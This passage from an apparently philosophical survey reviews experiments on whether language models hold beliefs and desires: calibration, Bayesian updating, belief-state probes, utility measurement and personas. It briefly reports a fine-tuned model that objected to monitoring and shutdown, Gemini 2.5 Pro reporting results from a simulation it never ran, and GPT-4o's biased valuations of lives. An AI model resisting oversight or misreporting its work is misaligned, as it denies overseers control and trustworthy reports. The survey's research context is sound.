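In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. They should have searched more often when their confidence was low. Most did so to a moderate extent, but for some models and measures there was practically no connection between confidence and searching. Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong, to see whether they more readily gave up answers they were less confident in. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller ones. Across all the experiments, how well a model's actions matched its confidence had an average correlation of 0.51 with its task performance but only 0.17 with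 its calibration, so calibration is of little use in predicting whether a model will act on the probabilities it states.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap when wrong answers carried a penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 80 percent confident. Models kept answering even as the penalties rose. Their stated confidence was fairly informative, and they would have lost far less by following it.

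This finding could mean that the models' stated confidence played no part in their decisions, or that they used it while pursuing a goal other than the one in the instructions. For example, a model whose training rewarded it for always attempting an answer might act as if answering were valuable in itself. To find out whether a model acts on its credences, we therefore need a test that doesn't assume we know its goal.

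### Diagnoses without an assumed utility

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised such a test in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* and developed it further in a later version, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. An interpreter who can choose both beliefs and desires can rationalise any behaviour. Yamin and colleagues choose whichever desires fit best, but they fix the beliefs as the probabilities the model states, so the interpretation can fail. They see this as a way to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use.

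Yamin and colleagues gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, so that the number couldn't influence the choice, they gave the same description and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Two of the four tasks used real records, about structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used cases generated from an expert's probability models of fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on each task, for 16 combinations of model and task. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times.

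One test checks whether a model's stated probability includes everything it knows about a patient's condition that affects its decision. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 for each of 200 patients, 60 of whom have the condition. It diagnoses the condition in 60 patients and rules it out in the other 140. If 0.3 summarises what the model knows, these decisions must come from chance or from something unrelated to the illness, so the condition should be equally common in both groups. If instead 30 of the 60 diagnosed patients have it (50 percent), compared with 30 of the other 140 (21 percent), the model must have used information about the patients that it left out of its stated probability. A model can pass this test even if the 0.3 is inaccurate, for example if half the patients in each group have the condition.

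The other test is whether decisions change in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. If missing a case is as bad as a false alarm, the advantage of diagnosing over ruling out is proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the condition. If missing a case is nine times as bad, it is proportional to 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1. Diagnosing becomes better at 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, but in both the advantage grows steadily with p. An agent that makes occasional random errors should therefore diagnose more often as p rises. No utilities could explain a model that diagnosed 5 percent of patients when it stated 0.1, 40 percent when it stated 0.3 and 25 percent when it stated 0.5. A model whose diagnosis rate fell throughout would pass, because the test allows utilities that favor wrong decisions. When deferring is also an option, the test is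 whether a single set of utilities makes the whole pattern of choices move in one direction.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour in the cases tested is indistinguishable from that of some slightly erratic utility maximiser whose credences are the stated ones. Passing doesn't establish that the model has those credences. A deceiver could state false probabilities and make every decision as if it believed them. A machine that stated random numbers and chose at random would also pass the first test, since its choices would carry no information about anyone's health. Failing is more informative, because it rules out every utility maximiser of this kind with the stated credences, whatever its preferences.

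All 16 combinations failed the strict version of the first test. Correcting the stated probabilities for general over- or underconfidence didn't help. To see how much information the models had left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's real condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the error by an average of 15 percent for Llama, 6 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 5 percent for both DeepSeek and GPT-5 with high reasoning. The reduction varied widely between tasks. For heart disease, it was between 10 and 22 percent for every model, including the strong ones.

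The models did better on the second test. In nine combinations, the choices moved strictly in one direction as the stated probability rose. In six more, the results were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed level but never reversed. Only Llama, on the fever cases, clearly violated the condition. Wilder, one of the researchers, concludes that strong models come close to satisfying both conditions and that describing them as having beliefs is useful for simple tasks like these.

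The 16 failures out of 16 on the first test are also less damaging than they look. A doctor might always act on her exact credence but round it to the nearest 10 percent when she states it. She would say 0.3 whether her credence was 0.26 or 0.34. If she diagnosed only when her credence was above 0.3, the patients she diagnosed would be ill slightly more often than the others for whom she said 0.3. With enough patients she would fail the test, but this would show only that her stated number was an imperfect reading of her credence. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its existence, and Llama's gap is too large to dismiss so easily.

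The models also had trouble with the law of total probability. Yamin and colleagues asked them for a patient's overall risk, the risk given each possible value of some further fact, and the probability of each value. The models' answers were usually much less consistent with one another than those of a statistical model trained on the real frequencies. No language model was consistently the best, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. Evidently an agent can act regularly on its stated probabilities even if they don't obey the probability axioms, which is a problem for anyone who expects a single measure of how close a system comes to the Bayesian ideal.

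### One number behind sixteen answers

If stated probabilities imperfectly measure something else, a researcher can try to infer it from many answers at once. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with nine models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). The strongest of the nine are newer than the models in the diagnosis study. The models had to decide whether to screen patients for kidney disease, identify the secret werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predict the results of social science experiments.

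Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases per task, three asking for a probability judgement and 13 for a decision. For each case, they then looked for a single number between 0 and 1 that would predict all 16 answers, and they interpret this number as the model's degree of belief. They required that the model be more likely to choose the action suited to the event happening when the number is higher, because without some such restriction one number could encode any pattern of answers.

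This worked well for the most capable models. Their probability judgements alone were enough to predict their decisions on new cases, and vice versa. Given two cases with different answers, the predictions put them in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case, or a more flexible relation between the number and the answers, didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90 percent as useful for prediction as all the other answers together, which partly answers Keeling and Street's doubts about stated confidence.

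Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision to a model in three ways. They told it to act if the event was more than a third likely, that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it could take a bet that gained 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it didn't. An agent that maximises expected points would make the same choice each time. A weaker model might give an event a probability of 0.6 and still turn down the bet, though the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. Such models often needed more confidence to bet than to act when the same decision was described differently. This might be risk aversion. Their choices still varied systematically with the inferred probability, so they may have had degrees of belief but misapplied the stated rule. The differences between descriptions largely disappeared in the strongest models.

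Pal and colleagues' models looked much worse than Smolin and Wilder's, and stronger ones did not consistently do better. Pal and colleagues' models were older, but the tasks also differed. A prediction market requires the bettor to compare its own probability with the market's, while Smolin and Wilder's bets state only what the bettor stands to win or lose. Smolin and Wilder's main measure is also more forgiving. A model that always demanded too much confidence before acting would count as predictable, even though it disobeyed its instructions.

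A critic could suggest that the inferred number describes the patient more than the model. Old age and diabetes make kidney disease more likely, so if the model had 16 separate habits that all responded to those facts, its answers would rise and fall together. One number would predict them all, even though the model had no single opinion about the patient. The habits would all have to weigh the facts in the same way, which would be a strange coincidence if they had nothing in common, but the answers alone can't rule it out.

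This makes little difference to an interpretationist, because one degree of belief still predicts what the model does across many kinds of question, including some not used to fit the prediction. A representationalist will want to find a state inside the network that corresponds to the number, change it, and see whether all 16 answers change together.

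## Whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires

A single credence of 0.3 in rain might explain everything a chatbot says and does about the weather. But the chatbot would fall short of the Bayesian ideal if that credence stayed at 0.3 after a forecast of rain. Conditionalisation required Mary's credence to rise from 0.3 to 0.6.

A language model normally receives evidence in its prompt, the text it reads before answering. Its trained weights stay the same throughout the conversation. A researcher can therefore get a probability from the model with and without the evidence in the prompt, and compare the difference with the change Bayes' rule requires.

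In one sense, every language model updates as Bayes' rule requires, because its probabilities for text always conditionalise on earlier text. The probability of a passage is the product of its next-word probabilities, so dividing the probability of "it will rain" by that of "it will" gives the model's probability of "rain" after "it will". This holds even for a network with random weights. Tests are needed to show whether a model also treats the text as evidence about something else, such as the weather or a coin.

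The coin makes a convenient standard, which Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, used to test models. Suppose that at the start every chance of heads, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. Each flip then shifts weight towards the chances that made its result probable, and the probability of heads on the next flip works out as

(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

so after 7 heads in 10 flips it is 8/12, or about 0.67, whatever order they came in. A model that answers 0.55 has learned too little from the flips, and one that answers 0.9 has overreacted. Copying the observed frequency would give 0.7, which is close, but after a single head it would give 1, when the Bayesian answer is 2/3.

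### Learning from examples

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish", although "a physicist" would also have been true. Nobody had trained it to learn from lists of examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that such a network implicitly infers what kind of document its input comes from. A Wikipedia biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict biographies well, a network must infer which pattern a document follows, and it can do the same with a prompt.

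Suppose two patterns are equally likely. In one, a nationality follows "was" 80 percent of the time, and in the other, 20 percent. Each example that contains a nationality multiplies the odds on the first pattern by 4, so after two such examples the odds are 16 to 1. The probability that a nationality comes next rises from 0.5 to (16 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 17, or about 0.76.

Prompts of this kind differ from the real documents a network is trained on, since biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the network still identifies the right pattern as examples accumulate, provided that each example reveals more about the pattern than the strange format obscures. They assumed that the network had learned its training text perfectly, and that the text came from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that produce symbols as they move between hidden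 states. The proof is therefore about an ideal predictor of artificial text. When the researchers trained small networks on such text, the networks did learn from examples, but their accuracy depended on the order of the examples, which shouldn't matter to a Bayesian who regards the examples as independent. Larger networks also learned better from examples than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, and the theory doesn't explain why.

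### The martingale test

We can check for one kind of Bayesian consistency without knowing what a model assumed at the start. Take the reasoner who has seen 7 heads in 10 flips, and let it invent the next flip using its own probabilities. Two times in three it will invent a head, and its probability for the following flip will be 9/13. Otherwise it will invent a tail, and the probability will be 8/13. The average is

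2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3

which is where it started. An invented flip contains no news about the coin, so it can't change a Bayesian's predictions on average, however many flips the reasoner invents. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call this the martingale property, after the mathematical term for a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present one.

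They explain its importance with the example of a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to invent the rest. If the model's average prediction for a patient depends on how many other results it has already invented, the company's conclusion will depend on the order in which the model fills the gaps.

Falck and colleagues gave models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the results of 50 coin flips and repeatedly had them generate more. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, more models drifted outside that range. Most models also drifted clearly when the data were numbers from a bell curve, as did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the data were short descriptions of patients' symptoms and illnesses. Some models' uncertainty shrank too slowly as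 they received more data. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from prompts is not Bayesian.

The longer runs are weaker evidence than the shorter ones. If a model had a 1 percent chance of losing track of the sequence at each flip, it would do so in 22 percent of runs of 25 flips and 63 percent of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues mostly relied on short runs for this reason. Their test also assumes that the order of the flips doesn't matter. A Bayesian who suspected that the flips came from a story in which the pattern of results was about to change could expect its predictions to drift. So a model that fails the test isn't treating the data as repeated flips of one coin, but it might still be following other assumptions. Passing doesn't show that a model learns from the flips, because a model that ignored them and always answered 0.5 would also have the martingale property.

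Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to a task closer to ordinary use. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting it off with five answers from separate runs removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers give the model information about how undecided it is, which a reasoner with a definite credence wouldn't need. They also point out that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't guarantee it.

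Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, object to treating sensitivity to order as a simple refutation of the claim that language models are Bayesian. They measure how much this sensitivity reduces accuracy, and find that models' predictions are closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequency, especially when the model has seen little data. Measuring the effect seems the better approach, since no one expects a network to match the ideal exactly.

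### Too little, too much or about right

Studies that give models real evidence disagree about how much the models update. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models often begin with a biased expectation about the coin but then broadly follow Bayes' rule, so most of their errors come from that initial bias. This is compatible with Falck and colleagues' results, because a model can respond well to flips it is given and still drift when it generates its own.

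In *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues showed seven open models 100 coin flips each, one at a time. The smaller models' estimates of the probability of heads stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0 or 1. The larger models' errors are harder to explain by a biased starting point. After about 75 heads in 100 flips, nearly any reasonable prior leads to a probability near 0.75, and a Bayesian could be almost certain of heads only if it had ruled out moderately biased coins in advance.

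In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of the prior by taking every number from the model itself. For example, they might measure how probable a model finds it that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare, and how probable each favourite makes the remark "I prefer reading social observers". Bayes' rule then determines how far the remark should shift the odds. Larger models' shifts were closer to the required size, but every model shifted too little. Among the ten models with detailed results, the average shift was between 30 and 48 percent of the required size on a logarithmic scale. If a remark should multiply the odds by 4, raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.8, a model that shifts half as far multiplies them by 2 and reaches only 0.67. Imran and colleagues tested only models of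 up to about 14 billion parameters without training as assistants, and they doubt that the probability of a sentence is always a good measure of credence in what it says.

All these models answered without reasoning first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' answers with and without reasoning. In one task, the prompt described eight classes of fictional protein, gave each a starting probability and stated how likely each class was to produce various experimental results. Without reasoning, all five models tested were far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. The three that could reason came very close when they did, and their remaining errors were in arithmetic. In a harder version that no formula can solve, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as necessary but reported results from one it had never run. Once it could run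 code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the right answer.

*BED-LLM* (2025) reported that models often fail to take account of evidence from earlier in a conversation, so it did much of the updating outside the model. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models could do about as well when they updated for themselves, which means the earlier advice to update outside the model needs revising.

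Still, calculating a probability isn't the same as changing one's mind. A student can solve an exercise about fictional proteins without believing that they exist. Twenty Questions is a better test of a model's own opinions, because Filbry and colleagues used the model's own judgements to set the probability of each answer. Reasoning helped there too, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for ten questions. But when the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers were usually inconsistent, so a model's consistency within one conversation may not carry over to others.

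### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Developers can also train a model to update better when it answers immediately. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learned which one the user wanted. It had to infer the user's tastes from the user's choices. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which began by treating all 624 possible sets of tastes as equally likely and applied Bayes' rule after each round.

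The Bayesian Assistant chose correctly 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Most of the eight language models improved little after the first round, and the best, Llama 3 70B, went from 45 to 58 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did giving them 30 rounds. The models were from 2024 and early 2025 and predate the reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested.

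Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on records of the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on records of an assistant that always knew the right answer. All the training was about flights. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the last round.

| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Online shopping |
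|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Right answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian guesses | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | Right answers | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian guesses | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right answers | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian guesses | 68 | 59 | 69 |

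Models learn better from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from right answers. The guesses depend only on what the assistant has seen, so a model can learn from them how to use the evidence. An assistant that already knows a user's tastes recommends the right flight in the first round, when nothing in the conversation supports the choice.

The gains on hotels and shopping are good evidence that the models learned more than a rule about flights. The shopping task used descriptions of real products, for which Qiu and colleagues couldn't easily have written a Bayesian program. The trained models also improved from round to round with 500 human users, and did better than the Bayesian Assistant, which did poorly with people whose choices didn't match their stated tastes. These results don't show whether a trained model stores probabilities for different tastes, a question Qiu and colleagues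 leave to researchers who can examine its internal workings.

### An ideal observer's probabilities inside a network

Interpretability researchers have looked for such probabilities in simpler cases. Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point sees "01". The 0 can't have been the random digit, because another 0 would have followed it, so the next digit is random and the one after that is certainly 0. If she sees "10" instead, either digit could have been the random one, with equal probability. The next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that will be 1 with a probability of 3/4. Her prediction for the next digit is the same in both cases, but her probabilities for the machine's hidden state differ, and she needs them to predict later digits.

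In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol produced by machines of this sort. They calculated the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to a machine's hidden states after every sequence, and used linear probes to look for these probabilities in the network's activity. For a machine with three hidden states, the ideal probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the probe recovered that fractal from the network. When the researchers shuffled which probabilities went with which sequence, the pattern disappeared.

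Another machine printed two random digits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. The network's internal states for different sequences were arranged much like the ideal observer's probabilities (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). The next-digit probabilities explained the arrangement poorly (R² = 0.31), so the network had learned to keep information it would need only later. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether it used these states to update.

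Since then, Agarwal's *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) has reported small transformers that reproduce Bayesian probabilities almost exactly in tasks they could not have memorised. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, by Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), found similar states in six ordinary language models, including Qwen3.5-9B, that had not been trained on these machines. Each model read a sequence of 20,000 symbols, such as "F Q V F Q", from a machine. Linear probes then recovered the ideal observer's probabilities with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the probabilities encoded for the last ten symbols with different ones, the model's prediction changed to fit the new ones. Random probabilities had no such effect.

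This is evidence that the models use the states, with some qualifications. Balcells and colleagues chose machines that the models could predict well. Qwen typically predicted only about as well as a program that looks at the last three to five symbols, even though its internal states seemed to contain more information than that. The intervention may also have worked by changing what the model expected next, without affecting its longer-term expectations. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a variable of this kind in realistic text, which is closer to ordinary language, and finds that a model tracks the ideal observer's probabilities for it.

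### Bayesian predictors and bad updaters

Researchers call these probabilities "belief states", but the term comes from the mathematics of prediction and would apply to any ideal predictor. We should expect training to produce belief states. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains that a Bayesian predictor is, by definition, the one that adapts fastest on average to the tasks it might face, so training a network to predict many kinds of sequence pushes it towards Bayesian predictions. A network that only predicts As, Bs and Cs can learn to make such predictions without wanting anything or using its predictions for anything. It would have no beliefs about the world on most theories of belief that philosophers have applied to language models. For Dennett, too, calling it a believer would add nothing to the description "predicts the next symbol well".

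The same mechanism could matter more in a chatbot, because the hidden causes of human writing include the weather, the location of Paris and what people want. A model that inferred those causes from text and used its inferences to give advice would have states much more like beliefs. The resemblance would come from the states' connection with advice and action, which a network can lack even if it matches Bayes' rule perfectly.

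A reasoner that departs from Bayes' rule can still have beliefs. Qiu and colleagues also had people recommend flights, and these people improved only from 39 to 47 percent, far below the Bayesian Assistant's 81 percent, but they surely had beliefs about what the users wanted. An interpreter can easily allow for a model whose probabilities always move half as far as they should. She would have more trouble with a model whose probabilities changed unpredictably whenever someone reordered the evidence, because she could no longer say what it had learned.

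Most of these experiments measure only the numbers a model gives. *BASIL* (2025) acknowledges this and uses "beliefs" to mean the probability estimates that researchers get by asking. To learn more, researchers could combine an updating test with Smolin and Wilder's method, which inferred one probability from 16 answers about a patient. They could add a new test result to the patient's record and check whether all 16 answers shift together and by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

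## Which desires to ascribe to a chatbot, and to which system

An umbrella shop puts a chatbot on its website. Mary asks it whether she should take an umbrella on tomorrow's walk, and it says yes. Perhaps it thinks rain is likely and wants to keep her dry, or perhaps it expects a dry day and wants to sell her an umbrella. As with Mary's own choices, more than one combination of belief and desire could explain the reply. Researchers often assume one of the two to infer the other. For instance, the speaker in Jessica's seminar sketch takes a model's reported beliefs as given and infers its utilities from its decisions.

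The belief and the desire must also belong to the same agent. If only the forecaster expects rain and only Mary minds getting wet, nobody has a reason to carry an umbrella. With people we rarely have to ask whose beliefs and desires we are describing, because each body usually has one person. But a trained network can hold thousands of conversations at once and take on a different character in each. These characters may act in ways that no single set of beliefs and desires could explain. Wilder asks whether they are then several agents running on one platform or one underlying agent with incoherent beliefs.

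### What the shop's chatbot wants

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take up both problems from an interpretationist standpoint in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They want an interpretation that predicts accurately, is powerful enough to be informative, and is tractable enough for people to use, as Beckmann and Butlin explain in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). Goldstein and Lederman propose that a chatbot in a given conversation tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, as its developers trained it to be, and that goals set in the prompt also shape what it does. They call this framework HHH+0.

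To compare this with other hypotheses, suppose the shop's hidden instructions tell the chatbot to promote a £60 umbrella. Mary says that she has a good umbrella at home, that the forecast is dry, and that she would love an excuse to buy a new one. She asks whether she needs the £60 umbrella for tomorrow.

| What the chatbot wants | The reply we should expect |
|---|---|
| To continue the text in the likeliest way | Whatever a shop's website would probably print next, such as a sales pitch |
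| To please Mary | Yes, she deserves it |
| To sell the umbrella, as instructed | Yes, it will probably rain |
| To be helpful, honest and harmless | No, and her old umbrella is good enough for the autumn too |
| To be helpful, honest and harmless, and to promote the umbrella | No, tomorrow looks dry, but the £60 umbrella is sturdier if she wants one for the autumn |

The last row is the sort of reply that HHH+0 predicts. But one such reply wouldn't prove HHH+0 right, because a chatbot that only wanted to please Mary might say the same thing if it thought she valued honesty. The interpreter should therefore vary the situation, for example by deleting the shop's instructions, having Mary say that she hates sales talk, or changing the forecast to rain. HHH+0 predicts that the chatbot will promote the umbrella only when the instructions tell it to, and will never invent rain. If that happens,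 someone who thinks the chatbot only wants to please would have to ascribe a new belief about Mary to it in each situation.

The hypothesis about likely text has a different weakness. If "likely" means likely according to the network itself, the hypothesis will nearly always be right, since the software picks words the network makes likely. But the interpreter couldn't find out which reply was likely without running the network, so she would be no better off than someone who explains Mary's behaviour by saying Mary wants to do exactly what she does.

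Beckmann and Butlin think that HHH+0 misses some of what chatbots do. Chalmers receives emails from people who believe that a conscious being, which he calls Aura, has emerged in their long conversations with a chatbot. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, a model began to behave like Aura after a user kept asking it to focus on its own experience. Nobody had told it to claim consciousness, and being helpful, honest and harmless doesn't obviously require it. Other researchers trained a model on just 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which it claimed to be conscious. After this training, the model also expressed a desire for autonomy and objected to monitoring and shutdown.

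Beckmann and Butlin suggest predicting a chatbot's behaviour by identifying which of a few recurring characters it has adopted. This should be more accurate than HHH+0 in conversations like these, and a short list of characters is easy to use. But the interpreter also has to know when a chatbot will change character. If she can tell only once it talks like Aura, she has explained the change but not predicted it.

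### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what language models want by having them choose between outcomes, rather than by starting with a list of likely desires. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which outcome each model would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each selected pair repeatedly, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

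They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these frequencies. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.6 / 0.71, or about 0.85, and the model should choose the parrot about 80 percent of the time. If one set of utilities accurately predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to calculate it, the preferences are largely coherent.

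This worked better for larger models. The largest models also had circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes. Random answers would be circular in 25 percent of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular.

Preferences that don't run in circles establish only a ranking. The Bayesian ideal also requires a gamble's utility to equal the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and found that the two values were closer in more capable models. The same was true when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election had roughly the utility one would expect from the utilities of the individual candidates.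 This tests belief and desire together, because the model has to supply the candidates' chances itself.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly, so an interpreter has to decide whether the denial or the pattern of choices is better evidence of what it wants.

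The method also hides some instability in the models' answers. Suppose a model chooses the parrot 90 percent of the time when it is option A, but only 60 percent when it is option B. Mazeika and colleagues would average these and record 75 percent. They would record a model that always answered "A" as indifferent between all 500 outcomes. Larger models were more consistent when the order changed, so order can't account for the main result. But an average over many conversations can be coherent even if the answer in any one conversation depends on which option came first. The models also had no way to register indifference, so the question itself may have created some of the recorded preferences.

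### Choices that cost nothing

Desires are supposed to lead to action, but a model can state a preference for a parrot without giving anything up. Mazeika and colleagues also asked some open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time, but these answers were still statements rather than actions.

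*Do LLMs Have Desires?* tests whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Models did tasks on which the quality of their work could vary, and in some cases better work would bring about a preferred outcome, such as saving more lives. Their work changed when the prompt urged them to try hard, gave them a role to play or hinted that the task was harmful, but not when better work would bring about an outcome they preferred. The paper concludes that a model's choices between two outcomes are no evidence of values that motivate behaviour as human values do.

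This is the strongest evidence against reading *Utility Engineering* as a study of desires, because the models responded to encouragement, which shows that they could vary their effort. But it has the same gap as the umbrella shop's reply. A model that wanted to save lives would have no reason to write a better essay unless it believed the essay would save someone, and a promise in a test prompt is easy to doubt. Researchers could check this by offering models a result that plainly depends on their work, such as whether a program they are writing runs.

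Cook, Modig and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more directly in *What Do LLMs Want?*. They say that language models don't want anything because they aren't sentient, although training gives them tendencies that resemble preferences. This assumes that only sentient beings can have desires, which interpretationists deny. The experiment on effort is more useful because it would count against desires on either view.

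A model's preferences can also change with the character it adopts. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 experiment, which they ran with others, that found a direction in a model's internal activity corresponding to how much it favours a task. In the ordinary assistant, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an "evil" character, the activity was high for phishing. This is better evidence of something like desire than a forced choice between "A" and "B", because it concerns an internal state. But if the state reverses whenever the character changes, it is doubtful that the network has one set of desires. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) had already found that a trait such as truthfulness can stay constant in some contexts and mirror the model's earlier behaviour in the conversation in others.

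### The network, the hardware and the conversation

Beckmann and Butlin list Chalmers's reasons for not ascribing beliefs and desires to the trained network itself. The network is an abstract object, a set of numbers and a rule for using them, and it would be the same object if no computer ever ran it. It doesn't change during a conversation, so it can't learn there that Mary owns an umbrella. Its behaviour also varies so much between settings that no single set of attitudes would predict it, and Goldstein and Lederman agree on this last point.

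A particular computer running the network does change, but it is no better a candidate. Mary's first message might go to a machine in New York, her second to one in Texas and her third to one in California. If the computer were the agent, Mary would have talked to three agents, each of which was also talking to many other people at the time.

Chalmers concludes that when we talk to a chatbot, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to a thread of memory. In his definition, which Congdon quotes, a thread is a series of running copies of a network, each of which receives the record of the conversation from the one before. The record of what a user said therefore stays in the thread, whichever machine is running. Chalmers compares threads to the two personalities, one for work and one for home, that share a human body in the television series *Severance*. He is inclined to think that memory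 and other psychological connections make someone the same person over time. If so, separate threads of memory are separate subjects.

A thread can continue even if the company switches to a different network halfway through the conversation. Congdon imagines a system that alternates between two companies' models, one word at a time. He expects that its replies would still make sense, and infers that threads exist, if at all, only at the level of single words. Chalmers could reply that a thread is a series of successors, each of which can be as brief as one likes. In Congdon's example, though, the stages of the thread may have only a transcript in common.

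Beckmann and Butlin think that a change of network brings a new mind, even if the new network continues the same transcript. While a network writes, it stores internal activity for every earlier word and uses it to choose the next one. Some of this activity looks like a plan, such as the rhyming words that a model activates before it writes a line of verse. In one case, a model activated "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it" and then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the plan, and it might finish the line with "habit" instead. Moving the same network to another computer needn't bring a new mind, because the network will recreate almost exactly the same activity when it reads the transcript.

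Whether it matters that a chatbot switches models mid-conversation depends on one's theory of belief. A representationalist has good reason to count two minds, because the internal states that would be the first model's beliefs and plans are gone. An interpretationist will ask whether the second model's behaviour continues the pattern of the first. If the shop's chatbot keeps giving Mary the same honest advice after the switch, the interpretationist can still predict both halves of the conversation with one interpretation, and needn't count two agents.

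### Personas

Beckmann and Butlin also consider a candidate that most philosophers have passed over, the persona, which they define as a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that recurs in different conversations. They base this on research into persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Researchers find a persona vector by comparing the network's activity when they prompt it to show a trait with its activity when they prompt it to suppress that trait. Adding activity along that direction strengthens the trait, and subtracting activity weakens it.

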